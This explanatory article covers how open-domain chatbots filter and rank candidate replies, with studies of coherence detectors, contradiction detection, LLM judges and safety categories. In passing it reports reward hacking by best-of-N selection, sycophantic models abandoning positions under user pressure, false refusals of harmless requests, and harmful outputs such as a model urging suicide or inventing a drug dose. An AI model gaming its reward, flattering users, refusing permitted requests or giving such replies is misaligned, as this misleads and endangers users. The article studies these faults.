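# Content filtering of candidate replies in open-domain chatbots: what is removed, how it is judged, and what it costs in engagement

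## How a chatbot picks one reply from several

An open-domain chatbot is meant to talk about anything, with no fixed task to complete. Many of these chatbots produce several candidate replies to the same message and send only one. A filter first removes the candidates that the operator considers unacceptable, whatever their other merits. A ranker then orders the rest and picks the one to send.

Filters mainly check for two kinds of fault. A reply may lack coherence, meaning that it makes no sense given the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own messages. Or it may contain questionable content, such as insults, sexual content or encouragement of self-harm. The ranker is meant to increase engagement, which is how much people use and return to a chatbot. Operators measure engagement by conversation length, return visits or ratings, none of which are known when a reply is chosen. The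 ranker therefore uses a signal for a single reply, such as whether the user answers it, as an engagement proxy.

### Where the candidates come from

The simplest source of replies is a template, a prewritten sentence that may have blanks to fill in. Retrieval finds something a person has already written, in film subtitles, news or social media. A generative model composes a new sentence word by word. University teams used all of these, and hybrids of them, in the first Alexa Prize, Amazon's 2017 competition for "socialbots" that people could talk to through their Alexa devices. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) explains that a system can arrange its sources as a waterfall, trying rules first, then retrieval, then generation. It can also run them side by side and use a ranker to choose.

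Some chatbots combine templates, retrieved sentences and generative models because each fails differently. Templates are accurate but cover few topics. Retrieved sentences are usually well formed, but only as relevant as the collection they come from. Generative models can respond to anything, but those of 2017 often responded with "I don't know."

A single generative model can also supply all the candidates. A language model picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes, so the same message can yield a different reply on each run. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on Google's dialogue model of that name, describes an early version that generated 16 candidates per turn and kept the one that scored best on probability and length. In the general procedure, now called best-of-N sampling, the chatbot generates N replies, scores each with a reward model (a model that predicts which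 replies people would prefer), and sends the top one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reports that the procedure is still widely used.

### The selection rule

A filter that uses scores removes any candidate that scores below a threshold. If there is one threshold for coherence and another for safety, the chatbot sends the candidate with the highest engagement score among those that meet both. If no candidate meets both, the chatbot needs a canned reply, a message written in advance for that situation.

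Suppose a user writes, "My dog died last night." The scores below are invented for illustration and run from 0 to 1. A high safety score means questionable content is unlikely. The thresholds are 0.6 for coherence and 0.8 for safety.

| Candidate | Coherence | Safety | Engagement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "I'm so sorry. What was her name?" | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.70 | Sent |
| B. "I love dogs! Do you like dogs?" | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.60 | Removed for coherence |
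| C. "Good, dogs are disgusting" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | Removed for safety |
| D. "I don't know" | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.10 | Passes, ranks below A |

The filter removes B and C, and the ranker places A above D. Without the filter, the chatbot would send C, which has the highest engagement score of the four because an outrageous reply may well provoke an answer.

Adding the three scores together instead of using thresholds would let a high score in one column make up for a low score in another. With equal weights A still wins, but C overtakes it once engagement counts for more than about 4.7 times as much as each of the other two. The selection rule excludes C however high its engagement score is.

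The rule depends on accurate scores and well-chosen thresholds. If the safety threshold is raised to 0.99, the filter removes A, and the bereaved owner gets "I don't know." Removing an acceptable reply like A is a false positive. If the threshold is lowered to 0.2, the filter lets C through and the ranker chooses it. Letting through an unacceptable reply like C is a false negative.

A filter cannot do the job alone, because evasive replies like candidate D are hard to fault. *LaMDA* cites a trivial program that responds to every question with "I don't know" and to every statement with "Ok," and human judges found 70% of its replies sensible. A ranker is needed to rank A above D.

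Actual systems depart from the rule. The fine-tuned LaMDA applied a threshold only to safety. It handled coherence in the ranking, where the probability that a reply was sensible counted three times as much as the probability that it was specific or that it was interesting. SlugBot, an Alexa Prize entrant, removed explicit content but only deducted 0.15 from the confidence score of a reply that strayed from the part of the program then leading the conversation (*SlugBot*, 2019). *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) reports that Microsoft's XiaoIce picked at random among the candidates whose ranking scores exceeded a preset threshold, which presumably made it less repetitive.

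### RubyStar

A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a socialbot named RubyStar in the 2017 Alexa Prize. *RubyStar* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail how the bot turns a message into a reply, with one important gap.

Amazon's software first turned the user's speech into text. RubyStar then estimated the topic, linked any names to Wikipedia entries, and matched the message to one of 42 common intents, which the team had defined by labeling 10,000 logged inputs. Next, it tried its sources of replies in a fixed order, starting with templates. It might tell a user who praised the film *Rush Hour* that it had dreamed of being Jackie Chan. Some templates drew on a backstory in which RubyStar had the personality of a nine-year-old girl, which the team chose to keep clear of politics and pornography. If no template fitted, RubyStar sent the message to Evi, Amazon's question-answering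 engine, and if Evi had no answer, to a set of neural models and a Twitter search.

RubyStar also filtered the results of its Twitter search. When a user asked how Neil Gorsuch had done in his confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, the search returned 100 tweets from the past week, the most that Twitter allowed. Cleaning the text and discarding duplicates left 48, and discarding tweets with too many misspelled words left 26. RubyStar drew one of these at random, so the other 25 never reached the ranker. None of these steps checked whether a tweet made sense as a reply or might offend.

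RubyStar then applied a content filter to eliminate "incoherent or questionable candidates." If more than one candidate remained, it chose first by priority and then by engagement, so the engagement score presumably mattered only between candidates of equal priority.

The team built the engagement ranker by training a classifier to tell popular Reddit comments (scores above 200) from ignored ones (scores of 0). It was right 79.7% of the time on a test set with 3,000 comments of each kind, where guessing would give 50%. Most of that success had little to do with what the comments said. The classifier still reached about 75% when given only external features (how soon the comment followed the post, how many upvotes the post had, and how far the two overlapped in wording), but about 60% when given only the comment's own wording and length. A candidate reply in a live conversation has no parent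 post with upvotes, so the 60% figure is arguably the better guide to what the ranker could contribute. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that accuracy at sorting comments into two classes may not reflect performance at ranking. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) later reduced the distortion in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* by comparing only replies that answered the same message and were posted within an hour of each other.

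Between May 15 and June 30, 2017, RubyStar collected 15,084 rated sessions, with an average of 2.57 out of 5. Users gave 45.5% of the conversations a 3 or higher. Ram and colleagues report a higher average, 2.87, for all 15 socialbots together by the end of the semifinals in mid-August. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that the overall average rose from 2.76 to 3.16 before the finals. The comparison is a little unfair to RubyStar because its figures stop before the semifinals began.

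It is impossible to know how much the filter raised or lowered the 2.57, because Liu and colleagues did not test it separately. They also give no rules, word list or threshold for it. They credit two other changes, the intent templates and an open question at the end of each template, with raising the daily average rating by 10%.

The RubyStar team's sample conversations suggest that the filter missed many bad replies. One user, whose words the speech recognizer seems to have garbled, told RubyStar "cool I dog his name is Louis." RubyStar replied with a tweet about coffee, avocado and saving for a doll's house, apparently because the tweet also contained "i dog." The user objected that this was not what they had asked. Another user complained that RubyStar "told me it didn't care about my life." In perhaps the oddest case, which the team listed among its good exchanges, a user asked, "am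 I worthless," and the neural model's reply began, "I like the way you think."

RubyStar was not alone in this. During the semifinals, trained analysts judged 20.8% to 28.6% of all the socialbots' replies incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. When Amazon caught a socialbot giving an inappropriate reply, it took the socialbot offline for at least six hours.

The rival team behind Alana, one of the three finalists, was more open about its filter. *Social Dialogue using an Ensemble Model with Neural Ranking* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) states that Alana discarded candidates that contained profanity, consisted of a single word or repeated earlier news. This filter would miss "Good, dogs are disgusting", which has four words and no profanity.

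*Chatbot System Architecture* (Mohammed and Aref, 2022) repeats the RubyStar socialbot's one-line description of its filter almost word for word, as a step in the standard design of any chatbot, without adding rules or a test.

### Why the filter comes before the ranker

Challa, Upasani and colleagues (2019) argue in *Generate, Filter, and Rank* that a separate filter is useful even if the ranker already gives bad candidates low scores. Working at Facebook on systems that state the weather forecast in a sentence, they objected that ranking alone mixes acceptability, which they regard as objective, with naturalness and similar qualities, which are matters of taste. A ranker that favors probable wording will give a correct sentence a lower score because it contains a rare place name. It may also give a higher score to a fluent sentence that gets the forecast wrong, since it has no access to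 the intended content. Ranking alone always selects a candidate, even when all of them are bad.

To see how often that last situation arises, the researchers had four generators each produce up to three replies for the same set of weather facts. Crowdworkers then judged about 33,000 replies in all. In about 12% of these scenarios, no candidate was grammatical, so even a perfect ranker could not have picked a grammatical reply.

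The ranker they tried did considerably worse than that minimum. Its top choice was ungrammatical in 29.4% of scenarios, so in roughly 17% it must have chosen an ungrammatical candidate over a grammatical one. With a filter applied before the ranker, that figure fell from 29.4% to 2.4%. The share of top choices that misstated the weather also fell, from 8.2% to 0.75%, although the filter checked only grammar.

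Challa and colleagues set the filter so strictly that 98% of the replies it passed were grammatical. At that setting, it passed only 72.8% of the grammatical replies it saw and wrongly rejected the rest. A strict filter also leaves the system with no candidate more often, and the researchers acknowledge that their design depends on a fallback, such as the sentence "Here's your weather forecast" above a card with the details.

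These numbers do not apply to open conversation. The ranker was simple, and the paper acknowledges that a better one would have made fewer mistakes. Weather reports also have right answers, whereas whether "I love dogs! Do you like dogs?" is acceptable depends on the message before it. The point about scenarios with no good candidate still applies, because it does not depend on the subject or the quality of the ranker.

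Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, make the same case for language models and trace the difficulty to the training data. Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one. These data determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave every comparison unchanged, so no particular score can mean "good enough" or serve as a threshold. Rho and Lee therefore let annotators reject all the replies on offer. A reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an annotator chooses it to the probability that the annotator rejects everything. A score of zero means the two are equally likely, and a reply that scores below zero is unacceptable.

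Rho and Lee also found that generating more candidates can do harm. In a test on 1,000 prompts, best-of-N selected an unacceptable reply with an acceptable score 104 times when N was 1 and 210 times when N was 32. (They call these false positives because their model wrongly approves the reply. For a filter, they are false negatives.) On a hard prompt, nearly all candidates are bad, and each additional one gives the reward model another chance to overrate a bad reply. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of candidates, in their case from 0.26 for four to about 0.75 for 32. With that adjustment and a check after the first 16 candidates, the count fell from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The experiment was small, with a 270-million-parameter model continuing film reviews and a sentiment classifier judging the results instead of people.

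*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also reports a case in which the reward model's score kept rising with N while the accuracy of the selected answers peaked and then fell. Sriraman and Block discuss the underlying problem as reward hacking, in which a reply earns a high predicted reward through a weakness in the reward model without being any better.

The ranker can do the filtering itself. *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on reward models, includes a prompt that instructs a language model to compare two replies by first eliminating any that is harmful, then any that is inaccurate, then any that is off topic, and only then considering which is more complete or more helpful. This follows the order that Challa and colleagues recommend. But the prompt permits only two verdicts, the first reply or the second, so the model must pick one even if both are harmful.

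### When one model writes a single reply

A large language model can generate one reply and send it without comparing candidates. Selection then happens mostly during training. LaMDA was an early step in this direction. It still filtered and ranked candidates during conversations, but its developers also used the same scores to reduce 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000 that were safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained the model further on those.

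Meta has done something similar for the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. For each prompt from a sample of user traffic, a model generates several replies and a reward model scores them. If the best score reaches a threshold, the prompt and the highest-scoring reply become a training example. A model trained on many such examples tends to produce on its first attempt the kind of reply that a ranker would have picked. It can also learn a filter's mistakes. In every round, Meta's annotators look for false refusals, among other faults, in which the chatbot itself declines a harmless request.

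The safety filter is the part of the old design that remains in live use. Meta's system still automatically rejects unsafe messages and replies during conversations, while coherence depends largely on training. But the system no longer has several candidates to choose from. If the model's only response to the death of a dog is "Good, dogs are disgusting," the filter can block it, but the system must then generate another reply or use a canned one. In 2017, the socialbot Alana rarely ran out of candidates, and when it did, it sent a random fun fact.

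## Judging whether a reply makes sense

A coherence filter has to catch several very different faults, and detecting each one requires different information. Suppose the conversation about the dead dog continues. The chatbot, which said earlier that it had never had a pet, has asked for the dog's name, and the user has answered, "Rosie. She was twelve." Each of the replies below would be a different kind of mistake.

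| Fault | Example | What the detector compares the reply with |
|---|---|---|
| Off topic | "Have you seen any good films lately?" | The user's latest message |
| Contradicts the user | "I hope Rosie feels better soon" | Everything the user has said |
| Contradicts the chatbot | "My own dog is twelve too" | Everything the chatbot has said, and any description of its character |
| Repeats itself | "I'm so sorry. What was her name?" | The wording of the chatbot's earlier messages |
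| Fits any context | "I see" | Other conversations in which it would do equally well |

"I see" is the odd one out, because it makes perfect sense.

### Sensibleness and specificity

Google researchers judged blandness separately from other faults when they evaluated Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that they had trained on social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense in context. Workers were to say no if anything seemed off, whether confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, they were then asked whether it was specific to that context. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible response to "I love tennis," but it is less specific than a reply about Roger Federer because it would suit dozens of other remarks.

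Sensibleness is the percentage of replies that pass the first question, and specificity is the percentage that pass both. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the mean of the two. The researchers needed the second question because of GenericBot, which replies only "I don't know" or "ok." They compared GenericBot with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, and with people on a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations.

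| | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| People | 94% | 69% | 82% |

GenericBot beats DialoGPT when replies are judged only on sensibleness. A chatbot that says almost nothing has few chances to be wrong, although the judges did reject "ok" as a response to "You must have read a lot of books." A coherence filter also favors bland replies, and raising its threshold probably strengthens this bias because bland replies are the most likely to pass.

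The judges often disagreed. Five workers labeled each reply, and they agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Adiwardana and colleagues consider this agreement reasonable for subjective questions because they report only averages over many labels. A filter, however, must decide on each reply individually, and people would often disagree about the right decision.

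### How Meena chose a reply

Meena's developers did not build a separate test of whether a candidate made sense. They relied on the model's own probabilities, in a procedure they called sample-and-rank. Meena took in up to seven turns of the conversation and generated 20 replies independently. It wrote each reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities:

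p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the model's raw score for token i, and T is the temperature, which was 0.88. A temperature below 1 favors likely tokens. If one token's raw score is 2 higher than another's, it is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1 and 9.7 times as likely at 0.88. Higher temperatures make rare words, such as names, more likely and also produce more mistakes.

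Meena then sent the candidate with the highest value of log P divided by the number of tokens, where P is the probability of the whole reply. Each added token lowers P, so without the division short replies would have a large advantage.

The paper illustrates this with the question "Why do you like the ocean?" The best-scoring sample included the lines "I like that it doesn't have anything in it. Just open water." The runner-up was a story about moving to Hawaii to study marine biology. For comparison, the researchers tried beam search, which builds replies by keeping only the most probable partial sentences at each step. Its top result was "Why don't you like the ocean?" and most of the rest were variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love it." The first reverses the user's question and the others contradict themselves, but all scored higher than any of the listed samples.

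A probable reply is not necessarily coherent. Ranking by probability helped Meena because random sampling had first supplied a varied set of candidates. Going from one candidate to 20 raised SSA by about 10 points, but with 400 candidates sensibleness fell, possibly because the most probable of 400 samples is closer to what beam search would find. Rho and Lee found a similar pattern with reward models.

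The best sample's printed score is −12.98, supposedly its average log probability per token. Picking tokens at random from Meena's vocabulary of about 8,000 would give an average of about −9, so the scores must come from some other calculation. The ranking of the replies may still be right.

### The rule against repetition

About a third of the conversations with the basic version of Meena became repetitive toward the end. In one of the worst, a user asked, "are you lying to me?" and Meena replied, "I'd love to go to Japan too." The researchers added a rule that removes a candidate if it shares a long common subsequence (a series of words in the same order) with an earlier turn, but they do not specify the length that triggers removal.

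The repetition rule was one of two main changes in the full version of Meena. The other limited sampling to the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, at a temperature of 1. The new sampling raised SSA from 72% to 74%, and adding the rule brought it to 79%, compared with 86% for people in the same kind of free conversation. A safety classifier was also removing candidates when the researchers measured the 79%, so the rule may not account for all of the 5-point gain. The paper's text does not break down the rise into sensibleness and specificity.

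A rule based on shared wording misses repetition in slightly different words. The paper prints ten randomly chosen conversations with the full version. In the last one, Meena tells a Californian three times that it has "always wanted to go" there. The rule could also block repetition the user asked for. Athena, an Alexa Prize socialbot discussed below, avoided a similar problem by bypassing its ranker when users asked it to repeat itself.

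The same ten conversations include faults that no repetition rule could catch. Meena told one user that it was putting off writing a paper, and two messages later asked, "What's your paper on?" It also claimed to live in southern Arizona, where there was "plenty of surfing to be had."

### Detecting contradictions

In natural language inference (NLI), an established task, a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) applied this to chatbots that play a character. Its material came from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker acted out a short description containing sentences such as "I have a pet dog."

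Annotators reduced each of 10,832 descriptive sentences to a triple such as (I, have pet, dog), and software attached the triples to matching lines of conversation, so people did not have to label every pair of sentences. Two sentences with the same triple count as entailment. Swapping the relation (liking cooking for disliking it), the thing described (short for tall) or a number (three sisters for four) produces a contradiction. This definition is looser than logical contradiction, so "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" count because the same person is unlikely to say both.

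This produced 310,110 training pairs, and the best model labeled 88.2% of the test pairs correctly. One type of model scored 85.7% after training on the dialogue pairs, but 46.4% after training on a standard NLI dataset based on image captions. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.5%.

Welleck and colleagues then used the detector to reorder a chatbot's candidates:

new score = s_i − λ(s_1 − s_k)c_i

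Here s_i is the candidate's original score, s_1 and s_k are the scores of the candidates ranked first and kth, and c_i is the detector's confidence that the candidate contradicts the character, or 0 if it finds no contradiction. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1 and k at 10, if the detector is certain that the first-ranked candidate contradicts the character, that candidate drops to tenth place. In one example, the first-ranked reply for a character who loved country music was "yes. i do not like country though." After reordering, it was "i really like country. do you have any pets?"

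In tests where about a third of the candidates were contradictions, the detector reduced the share of top choices that contradicted the character from 32.5% to 9.0% for statements about possessions, from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes and dislikes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% for personal attributes. The benefit was smaller in live conversations. Crowdworkers chatted 100 times with each version of the chatbot and marked 23% of messages as contradictory without the detector and 19% with it. After a correction for harsh and lenient judges, the figures were 25% and 16%, with standard deviations of 8 and 6 points.

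This detector compared a reply only with the character's description. If the chatbot had said earlier that it never had a pet, and its description didn't mention pets, the detector would still accept "My own dog is twelve too." Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, used the same kind of check during training, rewarding a model for replies that agreed with its character.

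The next step was to check replies against the conversation itself. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes DECODE, a dataset for which crowdworkers continued existing dialogues so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said. They wrote 17,713 such dialogues and marked the messages involved. The researchers then compared two detector designs. One received the whole conversation as a single text. The other paired the new message with each of the speaker's earlier messages, scored every pair, and took the highest score as the probability of a contradiction.

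| Test | Whole conversation | Pairs of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Conversations between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Contradicted message deleted | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The whole-conversation detector performed best on dialogues like those in its training data, but the last row shows that it had learned to respond to something other than contradiction. In that test, the researchers deleted the earlier message, which removed the contradiction. The detector still reported one about two-thirds of the time, presumably because the final messages resembled those that crowdworkers write when asked for a contradiction.

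Another drawback of pairing is that the detector does not receive the user's messages, so it cannot catch replies that contradict or ignore them, such as "I hope Rosie feels better soon." It also cannot resolve "she" if only the user has mentioned Rosie by name. Such replies were a real problem at the time. For example, when someone asked Meena what it would do about a bird flying indoors in an empty office, it asked whether the office was "indoors or outdoors."

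Except in the last row, the accuracies in the table come from tests in which half of the dialogues contained a contradiction. Contradictions are much rarer in ordinary use. Nie, Williamson and colleagues also ran the better detector on complete chats with 8,933 messages, of which 381 were contradictions. It found 74.3% of them, but only 23.9% of the messages it flagged were contradictions, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 900 messages out of roughly 1,180. That percentage may be even lower in ordinary use, because the researchers had told some users to goad the chatbots into contradicting themselves.

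So many false positives may be tolerable when a chatbot has 40 candidates to choose from. The researchers tested this with BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot, at points in conversations where half of its original replies had been contradictions. With its usual sampling, people judged 31.8% of its replies contradictory. Meena's sample-and-rank procedure reduced that to 29.0%, and reordering 40 candidates with the detector reduced it to 25.6%. The detector flagged only 1.1% of the reordered replies as contradictions, but choosing the replies it rates least contradictory also tends to select contradictions it misses.

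With beam search, the detector reduced contradictions from 38.3% to 32.0%. The candidates were often near copies of one another, so if the first contradicted something, the others did too.

### Judging topic and interest

Other detectors try to judge each reply as a whole. *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (Yi, Goel and colleagues, 2019) used more than 15,000 Alexa Prize conversations. Annotators were slow to rate coherence and engagement directly, so they instead answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it was comprehensible and on topic (for coherence), and whether it was interesting and they wanted to continue the conversation (for engagement).

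The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the answers. Its input was the last five turns and a set of features, including the predicted topic, the names that appeared in both the reply and the user's message, and how similar the two were in meaning.

| Question | Share of yes answers | Accuracy | Matthews coefficient | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 80% | 84% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
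| On topic | 45% | 64% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Interesting | 16% | 83% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Want to continue | 71% | 75% | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The accuracies make the network's predictions look better than they are. Only 16% of replies were interesting, so always answering no would have been 84% accurate, one percentage point better than the network. The Matthews coefficient corrects for this imbalance, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The last column gives the correlations between the predictions and people's ratings of 2,000 replies for coherence and engagement together. Yi and colleagues describe these correlations as moderate to high, which somewhat overstates them.

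Even weak signals helped, mainly with engagement. The researchers had a model generate 15 candidates and a ranker choose among them using the four predictions. On a five-point scale, the average coherence rating rose from 2.34 to 2.42 and the engagement rating from 1.80 to 2.16. When the researchers also used the predictions to train the model, coherence reached 2.55 and engagement 2.31.

A reply can be on topic and still be incoherent. Athena, a socialbot from the University of California, Santa Cruz, had several sources of replies for each subject, so it often had to choose among candidates that were all on topic. In one conversation, it asked a user to name a favorite musician or band, and the user said no. The candidates included facts about the world's largest piano and smallest violin, but annotators preferred "So tell me, why do you like music?"

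Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023), in *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, collected 2,094 sets of candidate replies from live conversations and marked the replies they would use. In 19.1% of the 1,600 sets sampled by topic, no candidate was good. They then trained a ranker, Athena-RR, on these choices. Its inputs were the last four turns, the current and previous topics, and the source of each candidate.

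On 89 test sets, annotators approved Athena-RR's first choice 70.8% of the time. The figure was 56.2% for Athena's older rules, which were mostly meant to keep it on topic, and 47.2% for the best ready-made ranker, a version of the one Gao and colleagues trained on Reddit comments. DynaEval, a model trained to tell well-formed dialogues from corrupted ones, reached only 21.3%. A third system, FED, gave lower scores for "interesting," "engaging" and "specific" to the replies that annotators preferred.

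Athena-RR had an advantage because its training data came from the same socialbot and annotators as the test data. The annotators were the researchers and their lab mates. Only one person labeled each set, so the rate of agreement between annotators is unknown.

The team also tested Athena-RR on Alexa users, in an A/B test with 6,358 conversations. Conversations averaged 24.8 turns with Athena-RR and 15.0 with the old rules, and the average ratings were 3.77 and 3.64. The difference in length is probably inflated, because Harrison and colleagues counted a conversation for Athena-RR only if the ranker had chosen at least one reply, and a longer conversation gives it more chances to do so. They required conversations in both groups to reach the fourth system turn, when the ranker first became available, but that removes only part of the bias. Length and ratings measure engagement, so the test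 cannot show whether users found the replies more coherent.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can judge coherence from written instructions, without special training. How closely it agrees with people depends on how precise the question is. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about programming, used a model to rate the coherence of whole dialogues on a three-point scale. The model agreed moderately with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet when people rated one system significantly better than another, the model ranked the two in the same order 84.3% of the time. Errors about single dialogues tend to average out when systems are compared, but a filter can't rely on this because it has to judge individual replies.

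Agreement is much higher when the judge has a specific list of things to check. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, gave judges a written rubric for each response, and the best of them reached a kappa of 0.873. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) shows the same effect within one study, in which the judge had to identify when a model gave up its position under pressure from the user. Kappa was 0.917 in debates, where both sides stated their positions openly, but 0.69 for ethical questions and 0.631 for false assumptions, where positions were often implicit, as they tend to be in ordinary conversation.

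Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, tested language-model judges on conversations closer to everyday chat. They hired professional writers to produce dialogues on topics such as choosing a phone or planning a trip, had models suggest the next message at each point, and had five people judge each suggestion. Individual language-model judges were unreliable, but combining several of them with other measures improved the correlation with human judgments by about 30%.

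In pilot studies by Subasic and colleagues, annotators could say whether a reply was reasonable, but they struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The team therefore made reasonableness a yes-or-no question. This supports treating coherence as a threshold to pass, as Challa and colleagues do, and using other criteria to choose among coherent replies.

The newest models are much better at detecting contradictions. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a message that contradicted an earlier one by the same speaker. GPT-5, when simply asked to judge, found 86.8% of the contradictions, and 91.6% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o found 63.6%. A small Llama model found 94.4%, but it flagged nearly everything, so barely half of its flags were correct.

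These models also need the dialogue context, even though it did so much harm in the DECODE experiments. VISTA splits a message into separate claims and checks each one. When GPT-5 did the checking, it found 15.2% of the contradictions without the full dialogue and 86.4% with it. For example, a chatbot might say in one message that its brother is in the city and in another that he is out of town. Both could be true of someone with two brothers, so the model needs the conversation to tell that the messages refer to the same one.

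False positives remain a problem even for GPT-5. As a simple judge, it wrongly flagged 20 of the 250 dialogues without a contradiction, or 8%. If one in 20 of a chatbot's messages were a contradiction and these error rates held, GPT-5 would catch 43 of the 50 contradictions in 1,000 messages and wrongly flag 76 of the other 950 messages. Almost two-thirds of its flags would be false. The proportion would be higher if the chatbot contradicted itself less often.

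The claim-by-claim method is also slow. It took between 10 seconds and 3 minutes to check every turn of a dialogue, depending on the model. That is acceptable for evaluation or preparing training data, but awkward while a user is waiting.

### What still goes wrong in long conversations

Among the older faults, recent work most clearly shows that chatbots still lose track of what they have already said, now often by forgetting it. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) tested four open-weight models on puzzles whose requirements accumulate over several turns. When the models received structured feedback about their errors, they rarely contradicted themselves, but they still lost track of earlier commitments. Accuracy fell steeply as the conversations went on, even for the strongest model.

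These were logic problems, where software can check every answer, but something similar can happen in open conversation. If a user asks a chatbot to stop making jokes and it agrees, a joke 30 messages later breaks that agreement. The joke doesn't contradict any statement of fact, so a detector that looks for conflicting claims would miss it.

Avoiding one of these faults can also cause another. If a chatbot drops its opinion whenever a user objects, it avoids contradicting the user but becomes inconsistent with its own earlier replies.

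A chatbot's character can change gradually too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes several studies of this "persona drift." In one, from 2024, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. A 2026 study found that drift was especially common when the model reflected on itself or the user was emotionally vulnerable.

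## What counts as a questionable reply

A reply can be coherent and still be one the operator does not want to send, such as "Good, dogs are disgusting" in response to the news that a dog has died. Questionable content falls roughly into six categories, each with hard cases.

| Category | Typical example | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Insults and hate | Abuse of the user or of an ethnic group | An insult from the villain of a story |
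| Sexual content | An explicit description | An answer to a teenager's question about contraception |
| Self-harm and violence | Encouragement or instructions | A sympathetic conversation about a past suicide attempt |
| Dangerous advice | A made-up dose of a medicine | "Maybe you should see a doctor" |
| Personal data | A private person's home address | The office number of a member of Congress |
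| Controversial topics | An opinion on a presidential candidate | The date of the election |

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Microsoft recalled its Twitter chatbot Tay soon after its release in 2016 because it made racist comments. Bad advice can be just as serious. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) cites a case in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, recommended that a hypothetical patient kill themselves. Chatbots can also get medical facts wrong. When Sun and colleagues asked three chatbots what dose of the antibiotic levofloxacin treats pneumonia, DialoGPT suggested 1 mg a day, far below any real dose. Plato-2, a chatbot from Baidu, gave the harmless reply "What's levofloxacin?"

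### Replies that are harmful only in context

A word list would not catch RubyStar's reply "I like the way you think." It is usually an ordinary compliment, but it is questionable as an answer to "am I worthless?" BlenderBot later gave the same reply to a racist remark that celebrated a death.

Sun and colleagues separate replies that are unsafe in any context, such as a threat to punch women, from replies that look safe alone but are unsafe in context, such as "I think so" in answer to the claim that all Black people are violent. They divide the second group into six kinds.

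| Kind | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | Insults the user indirectly or curses back | "Aren't you?" to a user who has called it a troll |
| Ignoring risk | Overlooks or worsens a danger to the user's health | Approval, when a user asks whether suicide is the only way out |
| Unauthorized expertise | Gives medical advice although it is a general chatbot | A confident explanation of why pneumonia causes blood in urine |
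| Agreeing with toxicity | Endorses a harmful statement | "I agree, I would like to see this happen," about an act of violence |
| Biased opinion | Repeats a stereotype | "I bet the people there are pretty lazy," about Cape Verde |
| Continuing a sensitive topic | Takes a side on a divisive subject | "I don't like him at all," about Donald Trump |

The list has no category for sexual content, and the researchers acknowledge that it omits leaks of private information. Their dataset, DiaSafety, covers the first five kinds but leaves out the sixth, because people in different regions and cultures disagree about which topics are sensitive.

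DiaSafety contains 11,492 message-reply pairs, of which 5,181 are unsafe. Most of the pairs come from Reddit, and the rest from earlier datasets and chatbots. Annotators first judged each reply without its message, and the researchers kept only those that looked safe. For three of the five kinds of unsafe reply, annotators then judged the reply again alongside its message. For medical advice and toxic agreement, classifiers made this second judgment and were right 92% to 93% of the time in spot checks.

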